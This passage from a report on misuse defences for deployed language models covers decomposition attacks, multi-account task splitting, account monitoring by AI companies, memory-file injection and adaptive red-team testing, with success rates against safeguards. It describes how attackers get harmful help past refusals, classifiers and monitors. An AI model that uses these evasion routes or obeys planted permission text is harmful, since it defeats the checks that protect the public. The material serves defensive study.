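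The best defence is to treat users' claims about themselves as unverified, as the Cognitive Firewall's context gate does, and to judge what they are asking for. Bayes' rule shows why such a claim deserves little weight. Suppose a user has a 5% probability of planning a burglary, 60% of harmless users who ask this question would mention managing a building, and 50% of burglars would falsely say the same. The claim then lowers the probability of burglary only to about 4.2%. It would be much stronger evidence if burglars found it hard to make.

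Verifying users outside the conversation makes false claims harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a programme that gives approved security professionals wider access. In one test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a security flaw is real, the model completed 2.4% of tasks with standard access and 92% with the wider access. A service with such a programme can be strict with unverified users and still help experts. But verification excludes honest people who can't or won't prove who they are. OpenAI also acknowledges that attackers can take over trusted accounts and that trusted users can exceed their approved scope.

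### Harmless parts that reveal no shift

Decomposition avoids the other kind of evidence, a visible movement towards harm. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much decomposition helps an attacker, using 50 difficult multiple-choice biosecurity questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. A weak model without safeguards split each question into harmless-looking ones, sent these to a stronger model and combined the answers.

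| Model | Asked directly | Crescendo | Best single-message jailbreak | Improved decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 65.6% |

The figures are the share of questions answered correctly, and some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. Decomposition had by far its largest advantage with GPT-5, which almost never answered the questions directly. As chat models get better at refusing openly harmful requests, attackers may therefore have more reason to use decomposition, which is harder for a consistency check to detect than escalation.

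The parts were also hard to recognise one at a time. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the parts. After training on similar examples, it reached 0.89 and 0.76. Wei and colleagues found that about half of an attack's messages were enough on average to recover its progress, so even within one conversation, the early turns may carry less evidence than they seem to.

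A defence can respond by examining what the model's answers provide in combination, as TurnGate does. This works even if the user never states a goal, because the attacker has to receive the useful information at some point. The check also has to happen early, as another case from Talos shows. A user asked for a tool to flood computers with traffic, supposedly to test the protection on his home network. Later messages suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then objected repeatedly, but it had already provided the basic tool.

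A check on the accumulated answers might have detected sooner that the user was getting a working attack tool. But it can examine only the answers available to it. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the attacker used a separate model to combine the answers, where the service couldn't observe the result.

### Dividing a task between conversations and accounts

A service can link separate conversations by keeping a history for each account. Brown and colleagues tested this with simulated users who had each sent 10 to 400 messages. Their system scored every message, kept up to 30 of the most suspicious, and had a language model assess those together. With Llama 3 70B, the AUROC rose from 0.71 for separate judgements to 0.86 for joint ones. With the specially trained Llama Guard 3, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

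Keeping the most suspicious messages works better than keeping the latest ones, because ordinary messages can't push out older evidence as easily. But when a user's harmful messages were a small share of the total, false positives still rose considerably with every classifier tested. The method also assumes that the service can trace all of a person's messages to that person.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without that assumption. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task. They might belong to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking, or to one person who will combine the answers. If the messages, accounts and times are identical in both cases, any defence that relies only on this record must treat both cases the same way, however well it understands the messages.

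This puts a price on protection. Suppose an attacker and $c$ harmless users all ask for the same necessary part, and that the service can't tell them apart. If it blocks these requests with probability $r$, it stops the attack with probability $r$ and blocks $rc$ harmless requests on average. If it can afford to block $B$ harmless requests, the lowest attack success rate it can achieve is

$$\text{ASR} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{c}\right)$$

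With ten harmless users and a budget of one blocked request, the attack succeeds 90% of the time. The formula covers only a single attempt by the attacker. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one of five would pass about 97% of the time.

#### What happened in simulated traffic

Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful programming tasks that required 365 parts in total, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In the main test, the best practical defence within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed.

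A program that knew exactly what each request provided stopped every attack when it kept one record for all users, but it also blocked 22% of the harmless requests for the same parts. When it kept a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests but stopped none of the attacks that came from new accounts.

*TwinGate* (2026) describes a defence for traffic that a service can't trace. It connects messages by their apparent intent, without account information, and did substantially better than other defences in its original tests. Sun and colleagues tested an adaptation with limits on blocking unrelated traffic and harmless requests for the same parts. It blocked nothing when kept within both limits. With only the limit on harmless requests for the same parts, it blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. The adaptation may be worse than the original, but a defence that connects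 strangers' messages by apparent intent can be expected to make this kind of error.

These results depend on constructed traffic, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how many harmless users ask for the same parts as an attacker, or how easily real attackers can get accounts that a service can't connect. When Sun and colleagues gave harmless users stable accounts and the attacker new ones, an ideal defence could stop every attack limited to one attempt while blocking only about 0.8% of harmless requests. But at the same setting, the attack success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

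Defenders need to make it harder or more expensive for an attacker to open new accounts and try repeatedly. Sun and colleagues suggest payment, rate limits, reputation and credentials that prove something about a user without revealing their identity, though all of these also burden honest users. Monitoring account histories can also cause mistakes when many people share an account. If a hospital's staff share one, for example, a monitor might flag unrelated questions from a pharmacist and a virologist as parts of a single plot. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier for each end user, which reduces this risk when customers use it.

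### What AI laboratories say about account monitoring

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they look for misuse across conversations. An early example is *Clio* (2024), an Anthropic system that summarises conversations and groups similar ones so staff can find patterns without reading millions of chats. Anthropic used it to detect coordinated misuse that wasn't visible in any single conversation. The *Clio* paper reports that the system recovered the mix of topics in a synthetic dataset with 94% accuracy, and that no group contained private data in an audit of 5,000 conversations. Neither result measures how much misuse the system finds.

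In 2025 Anthropic described a related method called hierarchical summarisation. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries, which lets the monitor find harms that appear only across many interactions, such as click farms. Human reviewers can then concentrate on the cases it flags. *Building safeguards for Claude* adds that Anthropic investigates patterns of violations and may act against the whole account.

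Such monitoring needs stored messages, which caused conflict in 2026 with business customers, some of whom had agreements that the AI company would delete their data immediately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced 30-day storage for its most capable models from June 9, on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, and a log that reviewers can't alter records every access.

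Both companies have since announced ways to monitor without holding the data in readable form:

- OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published in August, acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately. A new system, which OpenAI was testing with early customers, looks for patterns across related interactions. Staff learn the type and severity of a problem but can't read the messages.
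- Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, describes automated review of a moving window of traffic, which customers can store in their own cloud accounts. Alerts go to the customer, whose own staff investigate them.

The second arrangement protects confidentiality well, but if an attack uses several companies' accounts, the customer's staff may see only the part that involves their own. A shorter storage period also exposes less private material, but it leaves less evidence to connect.

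OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. If an account reaches a defined risk threshold, the company may review, restrict or ban it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk. OpenAI can therefore be more cautious with these users without banning them, but a mistaken flag affects every later conversation. The system card calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because the same work can be defensive or malicious.

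None of these 2026 documents reports the recall or false positive rate of monitoring across conversations or accounts. OpenAI tests its real-time monitor on difficult examples, but the part of the system card on account enforcement has no results. The nearest figures on mistakes are older and cover all kinds of violations. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts, received 36,000 appeals and reversed about 1,500 bans. The reversals were about 4% of appeals, but that isn't a false positive rate, since wrongly banned users may not appeal and reviewers can make mistakes.

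### An analyser that reads the adversary's text

A language model that checks a conversation has to read text written by the person it is checking, and that text can contain false explanations or instructions addressed to the checker. Stored notes can carry such text into later conversations. Talos found users who wrote blanket permission into memory files, which the model they were using then read as background for later work. A checker that relied on those files would start each new conversation with the attacker's account of what was allowed.

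A designer can reduce the risk by separating the analyser from the chat model. The analyser gets its own instructions and receives the transcript only as material to judge. It can return only one of a few labels, and a program makes the decision. User-written notes about permission go into the transcript, not the analyser's instructions. An attacker then can't make the analyser do anything except return a label, but the label can still be wrong.

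In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material a model reads, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The tests concern AI agents working with outside content, so an analyser checking a user's intention might do better or worse.

A program that searches for words can't follow an attacker's instructions, but the attacker can evade it by choosing different words. Word matching would be a poor defence against the operators of one attack platform in the Talos study, who described each task with neutral verbs. Their AI agents carried out the tasks without the wider context.

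Combining checks that fail for different reasons therefore makes sense. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If the second check misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, 6% get past both. Using the same language model twice with similar instructions is probably closer to the second case. OpenAI says that, for biological risks, it trains the chat model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated. It also monitors the chat model's internal activity during some high-risk uses. If that activity suggests a harmful reply, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines the content. A check on the reply is also useful because it fails for different reasons than a check on the user's messages, since the attacker can influence the reply but doesn't write it.

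### Why old transcripts overstate robustness

Many of the defences in the earlier sections were tested on fixed transcripts, in which the attacker can't react to being blocked. These tests measure whether a defence stops previously recorded attacks, but a real attacker would look for one that gets through.

A test's result can depend heavily on which old attacks it uses. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts that attacking models had written to defeat its earlier models. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. As OpenAI points out, the low figure is a poor guide to how GPT-5.6 Sol handles ordinary traffic. The high figure could likewise overstate how well GPT-6 Astra would resist new attacks, although OpenAI generated half the prompts with an attacker it hadn't used in training.

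Sun and colleagues measured more directly how much adapting helps an attacker. Across 3,072 simulated settings, an attacker that never changed how it presented its requests had a median success rate of 47.2%. An attacker that learned only from whether each request passed reached 99.4%. In a separate test designed to favour the defence, one system stopped every attack when the attacker had a single attempt at each part, but 98.9% of attacks succeeded when the attacker could retry once.

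OpenAI's multi-turn test includes some of this pressure. The attackers respond to the model's answers, and if they get $n$ attempts, the model passes only if all $n$ fail. An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test, but OpenAI ran it without the production safeguards, so the result doesn't show how well the monitors work.

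A fair test of a consistency check would need several things that fixed transcripts lack:

- The designers freeze the defence and its thresholds before the test, and the attackers are ones that played no part in its development. The 20 adaptive attacks on the Cognitive Firewall came from its own designers.
- The attacker can respond to every reply and block, and can start again. The results state the budget and count an objective as lost if any attempt succeeds.
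- Some attackers know how the defence works. OpenAI's own red teamers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, and outside testers could see which stage had blocked them.
- The attacker can use several conversations and accounts, and the report states the cost of each. It also states whether the defence combines evidence by conversation, by account or across all users.
- Harmless users ask for the same information at the same settings, including some who work up to it gradually.

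The system card reports a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in which GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol, a drawback that the refusal rates alone would not show.

Even a good adaptive test can find only the weaknesses its attackers can discover. Four outside companies found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI then addressed those jailbreaks. One part of that internal work used about 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack. Few researchers could run a search that large, so they should report how much effort the attackers spent before giving up when they publish a result.
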